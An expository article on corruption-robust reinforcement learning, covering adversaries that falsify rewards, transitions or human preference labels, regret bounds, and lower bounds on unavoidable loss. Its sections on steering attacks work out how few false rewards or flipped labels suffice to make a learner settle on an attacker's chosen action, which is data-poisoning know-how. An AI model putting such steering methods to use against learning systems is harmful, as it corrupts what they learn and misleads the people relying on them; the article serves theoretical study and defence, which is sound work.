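# Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Feedback: How to Obtain and Check a Provable Guarantee

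## How a learning agent works and how false feedback misleads it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives feedback (usually a number called a reward), and adjusts what it does next. Nobody tells it which action would have been best. Advertising platforms, recommendation services and robots can learn this way, as can language models trained on human ratings.

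The usual mathematics assumes that feedback is honest, and that any noise in it behaves the same way from one day to the next. Researchers in corruption-robust reinforcement learning instead assume that an adversary falsifies some of the feedback, and they ask how much reward this can make the learner lose. They prove that the loss stays below a specified amount under explicit assumptions, including how powerful the adversary is.

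*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the model on which much of the later theory builds. Its first example is click fraud. A platform picks an ad for each page view and earns money when the visitor clicks. A competitor's bots run searches that bring up a particular ad and never click on it, so the ad looks worse than it is. Fake reviews can likewise make a restaurant look worse than it is on a recommendation site. Feedback can also mislead without malice, as when construction next door makes a good restaurant unpleasant for a while.

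### One decision per round

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. The learner has A actions, also called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Without corruption, each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, unknown to the learner, and each pull is an independent draw from it.

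Suppose a platform can show visitors one of two ads. They click on the first with probability 0.6 and on the second with probability 0.5 (real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic easy), and each click earns a reward of 1. If the platform only ever shows the second ad, it explores too little and never finds out that the first is better. If it alternates forever, it learns which ad is better but exploits too little, because it still shows the worse one half the time. A good algorithm has to divide its rounds between exploring and exploiting.

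### Several decisions in a row

Many tasks take more than one step, and early choices affect which options and rewards are available later. The standard model for such tasks is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), as defined in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019). It has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, earns a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The current state and action determine the probability distributions of the reward and the next state (the transition). After H steps the agent starts a new episode. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

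A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and step. Its value is the total reward it earns in an episode, on average. Trying out every policy is hopeless, because S states already allow A to the power S different rules for a single step. The Bellman equation avoids that search by working backwards from the end. Write V(h, s) for the most reward the agent can expect from step h onwards, starting in state s. Then

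V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(h+1, s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the mean reward of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and V(H+1, s) is 0 because nothing follows the last step.

Suppose an online shop shows each visitor two pages, so H = 2. On the first page it can show an ad or a free guide. The ad earns 0.4 on average and leaves the visitor indifferent, while the guide earns nothing but leaves 80% of visitors interested and 20% indifferent. On the second page, the best offer earns 1 from an interested visitor and 0.2 from an indifferent one, which are the last-step values. One step back, the ad is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the guide is worth 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the best policy shows the guide.

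In an MDP, the adversary can also falsify the record of which state follows an action. If the shop's records falsely show every reader of the guide as indifferent, the guide appears to be worth 0.2, and the shop switches to the ad. It then loses 0.24 per visitor, even though every reward in its records is genuine.

### What counts as learning well

Regret measures a learner's performance as the total reward the best fixed policy would have earned over all rounds minus the total the learner earned. With the two ads, each showing of the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret. This 0.1 is the gap, written Delta, which is the difference in true value between the best choice and the next best. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) computes regret from the true means even when the learner saw false rewards. This is called clean regret,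 and it suits click fraud because a bot that withholds clicks does not make the ad worse.

What matters most is how regret grows with T. The table leaves out constants and takes Delta = 0.1.

| Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T / Delta | 92 | 138 | 184 |
| square root of T | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Delta × T | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

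With regret of order √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 1,000 clicks over a million rounds is a thousandth of a click per round. With regret of order ln T / Delta, the average shrinks much faster. Regret proportional to T means the learner loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning.

No algorithm can do much better than the first two rows. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that for every algorithm there is some bandit on which its regret is at least of order √(AT). Distinguishing an arm with an average reward of 0.5 from one with a slightly higher average, 0.5 + x, takes on the order of 1/x² pulls. If x is about √(A/T), the learner runs out of rounds before it can tell which arm is better. The learner can achieve the logarithmic rate only when the gap is large enough to detect, and the 1/Delta in the formula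 grows without limit as the arms' average rewards get closer.

### Intervals, elimination and optimism

After n pulls of an arm, the arm's true mean reward is probably close to the average reward the learner has received. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, the chance that the true mean lies more than √(ln T / n) from the average is at most 2/T² for any given n. The confidence interval extends this distance, called the width, on each side of the average. With T at one million, ln T is 13.8, so the width is 0.37 after 100 pulls and 0.037 after 10,000.

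Action elimination uses the intervals to discard arms. The learner pulls all remaining arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its whole interval lies below another arm's. On the two ads with honest clicks, that happens roughly when the sum of the two widths, 2√(13.8/n), falls below the gap of 0.1, which takes about n = 5,500 showings of each ad. Each showing of the worse ad adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 550. In general, the learner pulls a bad arm on the order of ln T / Delta² times before dropping it, and each pull adds Delta to the regret, so the arm's total regret is on the order of ln T / Delta.

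Under optimism, the learner always picks the arm with the highest upper end of its interval instead of rotating through the arms. The upper end is the average reward plus an exploration bonus equal to the width. It can be high because the arm's rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried the arm, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to pull it. UCB1, the best-known algorithm of this kind, has the same regret bounds as elimination, up to constants.

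Both methods rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The width of the confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for false feedback.

### How 133 false zeros cost 100,000 clicks

Now suppose a competitor attacks the better ad while an elimination learner is still alternating between the two. Whenever the learner shows the better ad, the competitor prevents the platform from recording a click. As before, T is one million and the width is √(ln T / n).

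After n showings of each, the better ad has an average of 0 and the worse ad an average near 0.5. The learner drops the better ad once the difference exceeds the two widths together:

0.5 > 2√(13.8/n), which gives n of about 221.

(This can shift by a few dozen showings, depending on how many clicks the worse ad happens to get.) About 40% of the better ad's 221 showings would have brought no click anyway, so the competitor has changed only about 0.6 × 221 ≈ 133 rewards. The platform then shows the worse ad in all of the remaining 999,558 rounds and loses an average of 0.1 clicks per round. The total regret is just under 100,000 clicks, or about 750 lost clicks for each falsified reward.

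All the feedback after round 442 is genuine, but it doesn't correct the learner's mistake, because the learner can only learn about an ad by showing it and it never shows the better ad again. If it had kept showing the better ad, it would have recovered without any special defence. Even with 221 false zeros at the start, the better ad's average would have overtaken the worse ad's after about 1,330 showings, given genuine feedback from then on. The learner fails because it makes a permanent decision based on early data. Lykouris and colleagues identify this as the weakness of the classic algorithms, which base most of their decisions on a few observations from an initial phase.

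The attack depends on timing. If the attacker inserted the same 133 zeros at round 20,000, when a learner receiving only true feedback would already have discarded the worse ad, they would add nothing to clean regret, because the learner would have no other ad to switch to. The attack also does more damage per changed reward as the number of rounds T grows, because the number of changes it needs grows only with ln T while the damage grows with T. Over 100 million rounds, changing about 177 rewards would lose 10 million clicks.

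An optimistic learner does worse here, if anything. With a bonus equal to the same width, it stops showing the better ad after about 56 recorded zeros, because the upper end of that ad's interval has then fallen below 0.5 while the other ad's upper end stays above it. Producing those zeros takes about 34 changed rewards. The learner has not formally eliminated the better ad, but it has no more reason to show it again than if it had.

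### Algorithms that assume nothing about the rewards

A separate family of algorithms, for what the field calls adversarial bandits, starts from the opposite assumption: the rewards may follow any pattern at all, including one that somebody designed to do harm. The classic example is EXP3, which works with losses (1 minus the reward) and picks its arm at random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the procedure:

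1. Draw an arm according to the current probabilities and observe its loss.
2. Divide that loss by the probability of having drawn the arm, and record 0 for every other arm.
3. Add the result to each arm's running total, and make each arm's new probability proportional to exp(−η × total), where η is a small learning rate.

Dividing by the probability of drawing an arm corrects for the rounds in which the learner does not see that arm's loss. If it draws an arm one time in ten and the arm's loss is 0.8, the estimate is 8 that time and 0 the other nine, which averages to 0.8. The estimate is therefore right on average for every arm in every round, however the losses are generated. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this to show that the expected regret is at most √(2AT ln A), or about 1,665 for two ads and a million rounds.

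The same attack sets EXP3 back only temporarily. The learning rate behind that bound is √(2 ln A / (AT)), here about 0.0008. If the competitor wipes out the better ad's clicks in the first 222 rounds, again about 133 changes, that ad's running total of losses ends up about 111 higher than the other's, and its probability drops from 0.50 to about 0.48. The gap closes after roughly 1,100 honest rounds. EXP3 can recover because no arm's probability ever reaches zero. The bound applies to regret on the falsified rewards, but in this attack clean regret exceeds that by at most the 133 changes, so it is at most about 1,800.

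EXP3's caution limits the damage from false clicks but also slows its learning. After 10,000 rounds of honest clicks, EXP3 at this setting would still show the worse ad about 30% of the time, while elimination would be close to dropping it. EXP3's regret bound also grows like √T even when every click is honest. Going from a million rounds to 100 million raises that bound from 1,665 to about 16,650, while the regret of elimination on honest clicks rises from about 550 to about 740. Gupta and colleagues consider this a heavy sacrifice for robustness, which seems fair when nearly all the clicks are real.

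*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) recommends EXP3 as the safe choice when rewards are poorly described as independent draws from fixed distributions, and notes that optimistic algorithms can suffer regret proportional to T on certain sequences. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) support the second point with simulations in *Tsallis-INF*, where the gap between arms stayed fixed while the rewards of all arms rose and fell together. UCB1 had almost linear regret, and so did Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Their algorithm achieves the logarithmic rate on honest data and the √T rate against an adversary, without being told in advance which it faces.

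Most real cases lie between the two extremes, with thousands of honest visitors and a few hundred bots. Lykouris and colleagues set the goal that researchers still pursue for these cases: near-optimal performance on clean data, and a loss that grows gradually with the corruption. The budget C measures the corruption as the total size of the adversary's changes, which is about 133 in the ad example. Researchers usually express this goal as an additive bound, in which C is added to the clean-data regret rather than multiplying it. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes this form, o(T) + O(C), as a standard benchmark. Here o(T) is any regret that becomes negligible relative to T, and O(C) is a constant multiple of C. For the two ads, this would mean losing several hundred clicks to ordinary learning plus some multiple of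 133, whereas the elimination learner lost 100,000.

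## Stating what the adversary can change, what it sees and how the damage is counted

The size of C in that benchmark depends on whether one counts all the clicks that could have been erased or only those that actually were. In the attack on EXP3, the competitor erases the better ad's clicks for 222 rounds. Visitors would have clicked on that ad about 133 times if they had seen it in every round, but EXP3 showed it only about half the time, so the platform lost only about 65 clicks. Researchers use both counts, and a regret bound of 10C is 1,330 under the first and 650 under the second.

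Anyone stating a guarantee must therefore specify what the adversary can change, when it acts, how to total its changes, and whether to measure regret with the true rewards or the corrupted ones.

### What the adversary can change

False rewards are the simplest case. In round t the learner sees the true reward plus a change c_t, which can be positive or negative. If true rewards lie in a known range, the learner can clip any reported reward to that range, so a click count of 500 from a single visitor becomes 1. Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that, because of such clipping, their cap on each round's change affects the regret bound only through constants. *CRIMED* (2023) deals with random corruption of unlimited size. One false number could use up a budget on total size there, so it makes more sense to limit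 how often corruption happens.

An adversary that corrupts transitions may change either the actual next state or only the agent's observation of it. In the 2019 episodic model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary replaces the whole MDP for an episode, so the agent actually ends up in a different state. In Maity and Mitra's *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), the adversary falsifies only the agent's observation of the next state, as a sensing error or a logging failure might.

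An adversary that controls transitions weakens the possible guarantee far more than one that controls only rewards. If the adversary cannot change the transitions, a learner can keep its regret near the usual √T rate even when the adversary picks every reward, provided regret is measured with those same rewards. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say that this protection adds almost no regret. If the adversary controls every transition too, the best achievable regret against policies that may use the whole history is of order √((SA)^H × T), according to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions and H = 10 steps, the factor in front of √T is about 3 million. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume a limit on how much the adversary tampers with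 transitions.

An adversary may also rewrite whole records. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some information about each visitor (the context) before it acts. The adversary selects up to C rounds in advance and replaces the context and the rewards of all actions in those rounds. In a log that someone else collected, an adversary could also falsify the recorded actions and next states.

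Human feedback is often a binary label, such as which of two answers a person prefers. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. The learner gets only one label per trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), so it can't detect a flip by requesting a second label.

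In all these cases the data are false. An environment that changes after honest training is a separate problem with its own methods.

### When the adversary moves

The 2018 bandit model of Lykouris and colleagues has an action-blind adversary. Each round runs as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each action.
2. The environment draws a true reward for every action.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything from earlier rounds. It then sets a reported reward for every action.
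4. The learner draws its action and sees the reported reward for that action.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, assume an action-aware adversary:

1. The learner sees which actions are available and picks one.
2. The environment draws the true reward for that action.
3. The adversary sees the action and its reward, and chooses a change c_t.
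4. The learner sees the true reward plus c_t.

Both adversaries react to the past, so "adaptive" in a theorem could refer to either one. Other labels also vary in meaning between papers. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) calls the action-blind adversary weak and the action-aware one strong. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the action-blind one medium and uses "weak" for an adversary that does not react at all. The safest check is whether the adversary chooses its corruption before or after the learner draws its action.

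An action-blind adversary does not see the outcome of the learner's random draw. Suppose EXP3 currently gives an ad a probability of 0.01. When it draws that ad, it divides the observed loss by 0.01, so a false loss of 1 adds 100 to the ad's running total. If an action-blind adversary falsifies the ad's loss by 1 in 100 successive rounds, it can expect EXP3 to draw the ad once, so it uses 100 units of budget for an expected shift of 100. An action-aware adversary can wait until EXP3 draws the ad and get the same shift with 1 unit. Di and Gu identify this as the reason the usual estimates fail against an action-aware adversary.

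Regret bounds are larger for an action-aware adversary than for an action-blind one. For a bandit with A actions and a known budget C, Wang and colleagues find that an action-aware adversary adds regret of order AC, while an action-blind one adds order C. Regret is higher still if the learner does not know C. In a linear bandit, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its d features, Liu and colleagues find that the extra regret, ignoring logarithms, is of order dC for an action-aware adversary and √d × C for an action-blind one. With 100 features, these terms are 100C and 10C.

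A learner that never randomises gains nothing from facing the weaker, action-blind adversary, because the adversary can work out the next action in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm for linear bandits still suffers the order dC loss against this adversary. This includes elimination algorithms that rotate through their actions in a fixed order.

Click fraud is the standard motivation for the action-blind model but does not fit it well. A bot that loads a page sees which ad the platform chose before deciding whether to click, so it is action-aware. It would be action-blind only if it had to decide before seeing the ad. For real fraud, the action-aware bound seems safer.

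### Adding up the changes

In a simple example, a recommendation site suggests one of two restaurants, X and Y, in each of ten rounds and receives a rating between 0 and 1. An adversary plans false ratings for exactly four of these rounds.

| Round | Change to X | Change to Y | Site suggests | Largest change | Change to the suggested restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | X | 1 | 1 |
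| 3 | −1 | 0 | Y | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0 | Y | 0.5 | 0 |

Write c_t(a) for the change to action a in round t, and a_t for the action that the learner chose. Three common measures are:

- C_max = Σ max over a of |c_t(a)|, the sum of the largest changes. Here it is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.
- C_chosen = Σ |c_t(a_t)|, the sum of the changes to chosen actions only. Here it is 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5.
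- C_rms = √(T × Σ c_t²), where c_t is the largest change in round t. Here it is √(10 × 2.5) = 5.

Lykouris and colleagues use C_max for bandits, while He and colleagues use C_chosen. For some of their results, Wei and colleagues use C_rms, which is T times the root mean square of the changes. They apply it to changes in average rewards rather than in single draws.

For any set of changes, C_chosen is at most C_max, which is at most C_rms. Liu and colleagues list two more measures. A root-mean-square version for chosen actions only comes to about 3.5 here, and T times the single largest change comes to 10. The corruption level of the same ten rounds therefore ranges from 1.5 to 10, depending on the measure.

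C_rms is far larger than C_max when corruption is concentrated in a few rounds. With 133 changes of size 1 in a million rounds, C_max is 133 and C_rms is about 11,500. If every round is off by 0.01, both are 10,000. Such uniform errors arise when the learner's model of the rewards is slightly wrong everywhere, and Wei and colleagues introduced C_rms partly to recover known bounds for that problem. A bound in C_rms is much weaker against a short, intense attack.

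The choice between C_max and C_chosen is tied to the adversary's timing. Liu and colleagues observe that an action-aware adversary loses nothing by writing down its plan before the action is drawn ("if the site suggests X, lower the rating by 1; if Y, do nothing") and then carrying out the part that applies. C_chosen counts only the change in that part, while C_max counts the largest change in the plan, whichever action is drawn. So a paper that uses C_chosen can be describing an action-aware adversary even if it never mentions timing.

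### Measuring changes to transitions

A false transition has no obvious size, since "interested" and "indifferent" are not numbers. Wei and colleagues measure it by its possible effect on future reward, using the Bellman operator. This is the expression in brackets in the Bellman equation, applied to any guess V at the values of the next states:

(𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Let 𝒯_t be the same operator with the rewards and transitions that the adversary has put in place for episode t. The corruption in that episode is the largest difference the adversary could have made:

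c_t = max over s, a and V of | (𝒯V)(s, a) − (𝒯_tV)(s, a) |

where V may assign any value from 0 to H to each state. (Wei and colleagues scale rewards down to at most 1/H and multiply the result by H, which gives the same number.)

In the online shop with H = 2, the guide leaves 80% of visitors interested, but under the falsified transitions it leaves none. The worst V assigns 2 to interested visitors and 0 to indifferent ones, so c_t = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while the guide's actual value falls by only 0.64. The measure is pessimistic by design because it takes the worst case over every V, but it covers both rewards and transitions with a single number.

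In their episodic model, Lykouris and colleagues let C be the number of corrupted episodes, so each corrupted episode adds one to C regardless of the size of the change. This suits an attacker who takes over a few episodes completely, but it works poorly for gradual drift. An error of 0.001 in each of a million episodes gives a count of 1 million, although the errors sum to only 1,000.

### False data as a fraction

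Researchers usually limit the corrupted fraction, epsilon, when the size of a change has no natural limit or when the data are a fixed set of records. In the random form, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the corrupted records are selected at random. In Maity and Mitra's version, separate biased coin flips determine whether each reward and each observed next state is corrupted, and the adversary chooses the replacement values. Its choice may depend on the entire history, and the false reward may be of any size. In the stronger form, the adversary inspects the data and chooses which records to replace, up to a fraction epsilon of them.

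With 10,000 records and epsilon = 0.01, Huber's form corrupts 100 records on average, usually between 80 and 120. An adversary that picks its targets can replace at most 100, but it can do much more harm. Suppose an important state and action appear together in only 60 of the records. Under Huber's form, all 60 will more likely than not remain uncorrupted, whereas an adversary that picks its targets can replace all 60 and another 40 elsewhere.

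Gupta and colleagues mention an intermediate rule from earlier work, under which the corrupted share of the rounds so far may never exceed a set fraction. This rules out attacks concentrated at the start. The 133 false zeros that defeated the elimination learner were only 0.013% of a million rounds, but they were 30% of the first 442. A running limit of 1% would have allowed at most four false zeros in those 442 rounds.

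If the corrupted fraction epsilon stays fixed as T grows, the budget C is about epsilon × T, so the O(C) term in an additive bound grows linearly with T. When rounds are contaminated at random, Gupta and colleagues obtain regret of order epsilon × T plus the usual logarithmic term. The average regret per round then settles at order epsilon instead of shrinking to zero.

### True rewards or falsified ones

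The alternative to clean regret uses the rewards as the adversary reported them. For reward corruption, converting between the two is simple. Let r_t(a) be the true reward and r_t(a) + c_t(a) the reported one. Against any fixed action a,

(regret on reported rewards) − (regret on true rewards) = Σ c_t(a) − Σ c_t(a_t)

Each sum on the right lies between −C_max and C_max, so the difference is at most 2 × C_max in either direction. This holds for every fixed action, including the best one. In the restaurant example, the false ratings lower X's total by 3 and the site's own total by 0.5, so the site's regret against X looks 2.5 smaller than it is, which is within the limit of 6. Using average rewards in place of individual draws adds sampling noise, which Gupta and colleagues show worsens their bounds by at most a logarithmic factor.

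This conversion explains why some published bounds seem to disagree. EXP3's √T bound limits regret on the reported rewards, so it contains no C and looks better than an additive bound, but clean regret may be larger by order C. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0, where the adversary swaps the rewards in a random half of the rounds. The actions then look identical in the reported rewards, so regret on those rewards stays small. But any learner picks the truly worse action about half the time, for a clean regret of about T/2.

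A bound can look tighter than another because it uses a different definition of regret. Jin and colleagues published a bound of the form G + √(GC), where G is roughly the regret on clean data. With G = 500 and C = 10,000, that is about 2,700, against 10,500 for G + C. But Wei and colleagues define regret differently, and when they compare this result with their own, they list it as G + C in their terms. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) has a bound of the same square-root form, so anyone comparing it with an additive bound should check the definition of regret before concluding that it is tighter.

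Converting a regret bound between the true and corrupted models is harder when transitions are falsified. In their episodic model, Lykouris and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy for each episode's own MDP, corrupted or not. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so switching the comparison to the true MDP adds at most H to the regret for each corrupted episode, or CH over C corrupted episodes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* cites a regret bound against the true model of order √T plus reward corruption plus transition corruption, omitting factors that do not depend on T. When the comparison is with the corrupted model, the reward term disappears but the transition term remains.

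Which regret is appropriate depends on whether the altered rewards are real. In click fraud they are not, so clean regret applies. If construction noise spoils a restaurant for a month, diners have worse evenings, so the site should care about the altered ratings. The 2018 model of Lykouris and colleagues treats the altered reward as the one the learner earns, even though click fraud is its leading example.

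### Four cases

The table applies the four choices to typical cases. Huber's form fits a sensor only if its faults are independent. For a sensor that sticks for an hour at a time, it would be safer to assume that an adversary picks the false readings.

| Case | What changes | What the adversary sees first | Measure | Basis for judging the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click fraud | Rewards | The ad on display (action-aware) | C_chosen | Clean regret |
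| Faulty sensor | Rewards and observed next states | Nothing, as faults strike at random | Epsilon, Huber's form | True rewards and transitions |
| Poisoned log | Whole records | The complete log | Epsilon, adversary picks the records | True value of the learned policy |
| Dishonest annotator | Preference labels | The trajectory and the honest label | Number of flipped labels | Honest preferences |

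## Working out what an attacker can force and what no defence can avoid

In click fraud, the first case in that table, a bot sees which ad is on display before it withholds a click. The bot can therefore decide which ad the platform ends up showing, as well as lower the platform's earnings. The better the platform learns from honest clicks, the fewer clicks the bot has to withhold to do this.

### Steering an undefended learner

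Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the learner to settle on a target action whose true average reward is v. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner picks any other action, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The learner then receives exactly the data it would get from an uncorrupted bandit in which the target has average reward v and every other action always gives 0.

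Let R be the learner's regret bound for that honest bandit. There, each pick of another action adds v to the regret, so on average

number of non-target picks ≤ R / v.

The attacker changes rewards only in rounds where the learner picks a non-target action, by at most 1 each time, so R / v bounds both the number of these rounds and the total change. If the learner has logarithmic regret, R is of order ln T / v for each non-target action, so an attacker with a budget of order ln T / v² per non-target action can make the learner pick the target in almost all of the T rounds.

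The attack that defeated the elimination learner with 133 false zeros was an example of this, with the worse ad as the target and v = 0.5. Lykouris and colleagues likewise state that defeating plain elimination takes order log T corrupted steps.

EXP3 withstood those 133 false zeros, but an action-aware attacker can steer it too by continuing to send them. EXP3's regret on the reported rewards is at most about 1,665 over a million rounds. Each showing of the better ad adds 0.5 to that regret, so EXP3 shows it at most 1,665 / 0.5 = 3,330 times on average. About 60% of those showings would have brought a click, so the attacker needs roughly 2,000 false zeros to hide them. The platform loses more than 99,000 clicks. EXP3's √T guarantee still holds because it applies to the reported rewards, on which the worse ad is better.

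An action-blind attacker would have to plan a false zero for every click the better ad might receive, about 600,000 over the million rounds.

The attack also requires the target's value v to be well above zero. With v = 0.01, the order ln T / v² is about 138,000 rounds out of a million, and with v = 0 the target never looks better than its rivals. The attacker could inflate the target's own rewards instead, but would then have to alter them in nearly every round.

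Linear contextual bandits have the same weakness if each action has its own d weights, which the learner multiplies by the visitor's features to predict the reward. A constant report of 0 fits that model with all the weights at 0, so the learner's guarantee still applies. If the target earns at least v on average for every visitor, the learner again picks other actions at most R / v times, which limits how many reports the attacker has to corrupt. That limit is logarithmic when R is. With a worst-case guarantee of order d√T, it is of order d√T / v, which is still a vanishing share of the rounds.

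If all actions share one set of weights, the attacker may be unable to force some target actions. An action whose features are the average of two other actions' features always earns the average of their mean rewards, so no choice of weights makes it strictly the best. The attacker therefore can't present the learner with a problem that looks uncorrupted and in which that action is strictly the best, so the argument fails.

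The argument applies to any algorithm with a regret bound R on clean data, including one designed to resist corruption. A defence can increase the corruption needed to steer the learner only by increasing R, and this trade-off becomes a strict limit when C is unknown to the learner.

### Why some loss of order C is unavoidable

A learner that knows C, and even the attacker's plan, still loses reward in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two actions, where one action's true reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0. The adversary makes the two look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess which is better and loses C/2 on average. The adversary doesn't need to see the learner's choices, and the limit holds for every algorithm, regardless of how well it does on clean data.

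A small gap between the ads' click rates doesn't reduce the platform's total loss. To make the two ads look alike, the competitor only has to lower the better ad's click rate from 0.6 to 0.5 by erasing one click in six. This uses 0.1 of the budget per round, so a budget of 133 lasts about 1,330 rounds. The platform guesses wrong in half of them and loses 0.1 clicks each time, for a total of 66.5, which is again C/2. The platform loses less per round, but the competitor can corrupt proportionally more rounds, as long as T is large enough to use up the budget.

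So no defence can remove the O(C) term from the additive benchmark. A defence for the two ads could at best reduce the damage from 100,000 clicks to about 67, plus the clicks that would be lost while learning even without an attack.

### Why the loss grows with the number of features

In a linear bandit with d features, an action-aware adversary can make the loss about d times larger, which matches the order dC that Liu and colleagues reported for such adversaries. A simple example shows why no algorithm can avoid this loss.

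Suppose the learner has d actions, where action i has only feature i. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Each time the learner tries the good action, the adversary changes the reported reward from 1 to 0, until another change would push the total corruption above its limit C. The learner therefore sees only zeros until it has tried the good action more than C times.

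In the first dC/2 rounds, the learner can try at most half of the actions C times or more. If the good action was chosen at random, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner has tried it fewer than C times and still doesn't know which one it is. In that case, it has missed a reward of 1 in at least dC/2 − C rounds. With 100 features and C = 133, that is 6,517 rounds.

The adversary can do this much with its budget because it corrupts the reward only when the learner tries the good action. An action-blind adversary facing a learner that randomises would have to erase the good action's reward in every round, whether or not the learner tried it, so 133 units would last 133 rounds. The example also works for an ordinary bandit with A in place of d, which explains the order AC that Wang and colleagues found for action-aware adversaries.

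The example uses the set of actions that is least convenient for the learner. If the learner could also choose an action that combines 50 features, it could test 50 directions in one round, and the adversary would have to hide those tests as well. No bound better than order dC holds for every set of actions, but particular applications may be easier.

### What fast learning on clean data gives up

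All the limits so far concern clean regret. Regret measured on the reported rewards need not be of order C, since EXP3's average regret stays of order √T however large C is. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with logarithmic regret on clean data cannot have comparable protection in every run. For any powers a and b with 0 < a < b < 1, there is a corruption level C between T^a and T^b, and an instance on which such a learner's regret is of order C with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows.

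The proof uses the fact that a fast learner hardly ever rechecks an arm it has rejected.

1. Take two arms with average rewards 1/2 − Delta and 1/2. If the learner's regret is at most c × ln T / Delta, it pulls the worse arm at most c × ln T / Delta² times on average.
2. Cut the rounds between T^a and T^b into stretches, each ending at three times the round where it began. The number of stretches is of order ln T, so in at least one of them, running from round C to round 3C, the learner pulls the rejected arm only a constant number of times on average.
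3. Suppose instead that the rejected arm's true average is 1/2 + Delta and the adversary pushed it down to 1/2 − Delta for the first C rounds only. From round C onwards the feedback is honest, and the rejected arm is the better one.
4. With some fixed probability, the learner's few pulls of that arm between rounds C and 3C give the same results as they would if the arm were still bad. The learner goes on ignoring it.

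Measured by the reported rewards, the learner leads the rejected arm by at most about 1.1 × Delta × C at round C. It then loses about 1.9 × Delta × C by round 3C and can regain at most about ln T afterwards, so its net loss is roughly 0.8 × Delta × C.

This is consistent with Zimmert and Seldin, whose algorithm has logarithmic regret on honest data and √T regret against an adversary, because their bounds are for average regret. In the construction above, if a learner notices the change soon after round C, it finishes with negative regret because it gained reward from the other arm while the adversary was active. In the average, these runs can offset the ones with high regret. When Lykouris and colleagues count negative regret as zero, the average again grows almost as fast as T^a, even for learners whose regret on honest data is slightly worse than logarithmic.

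The "fixed probability" can be extremely small. With Delta = 1/6, c = 1 and b − a = 1/2, the steps of the proof guarantee a probability of only about 10^−48. Actual failure rates can be far higher, and plain elimination would fail nearly every time. The theorem establishes how the loss grows with T but doesn't indicate how often a given platform would suffer it.

### When the adversary controls every transition

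False transitions can cause much larger regret. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) study a learner whose next state depends partly on an opponent it can't observe. They prove that the learner's regret against the best fixed policy can be of order √(2^H × T), or of order T when T is smaller than 2^H. This can happen with only two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

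Their hard case resembles a combination lock. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* has a version that is easy to follow:

1. The adversary picks a secret string of H bits, one per step, and keeps it for all episodes.
2. Each step has two possible states. In every episode, the adversary decides at random which of them is on track and which is off track, and doesn't tell the learner.
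3. The learner stays on track if its action matches the secret bit for that step. One wrong action takes it off track for the rest of the episode.
4. At the end, a learner that is still on track has a slightly better chance of a reward.

The learner is compared with a simple fixed policy that enters the right string and does better than chance in every episode. The states don't help the learner find that string, because it lands in either state with probability 1/2 whether its last action was right or wrong. Its only evidence is the reward at the end, which doesn't distinguish getting 19 of 20 bits right from getting none right.

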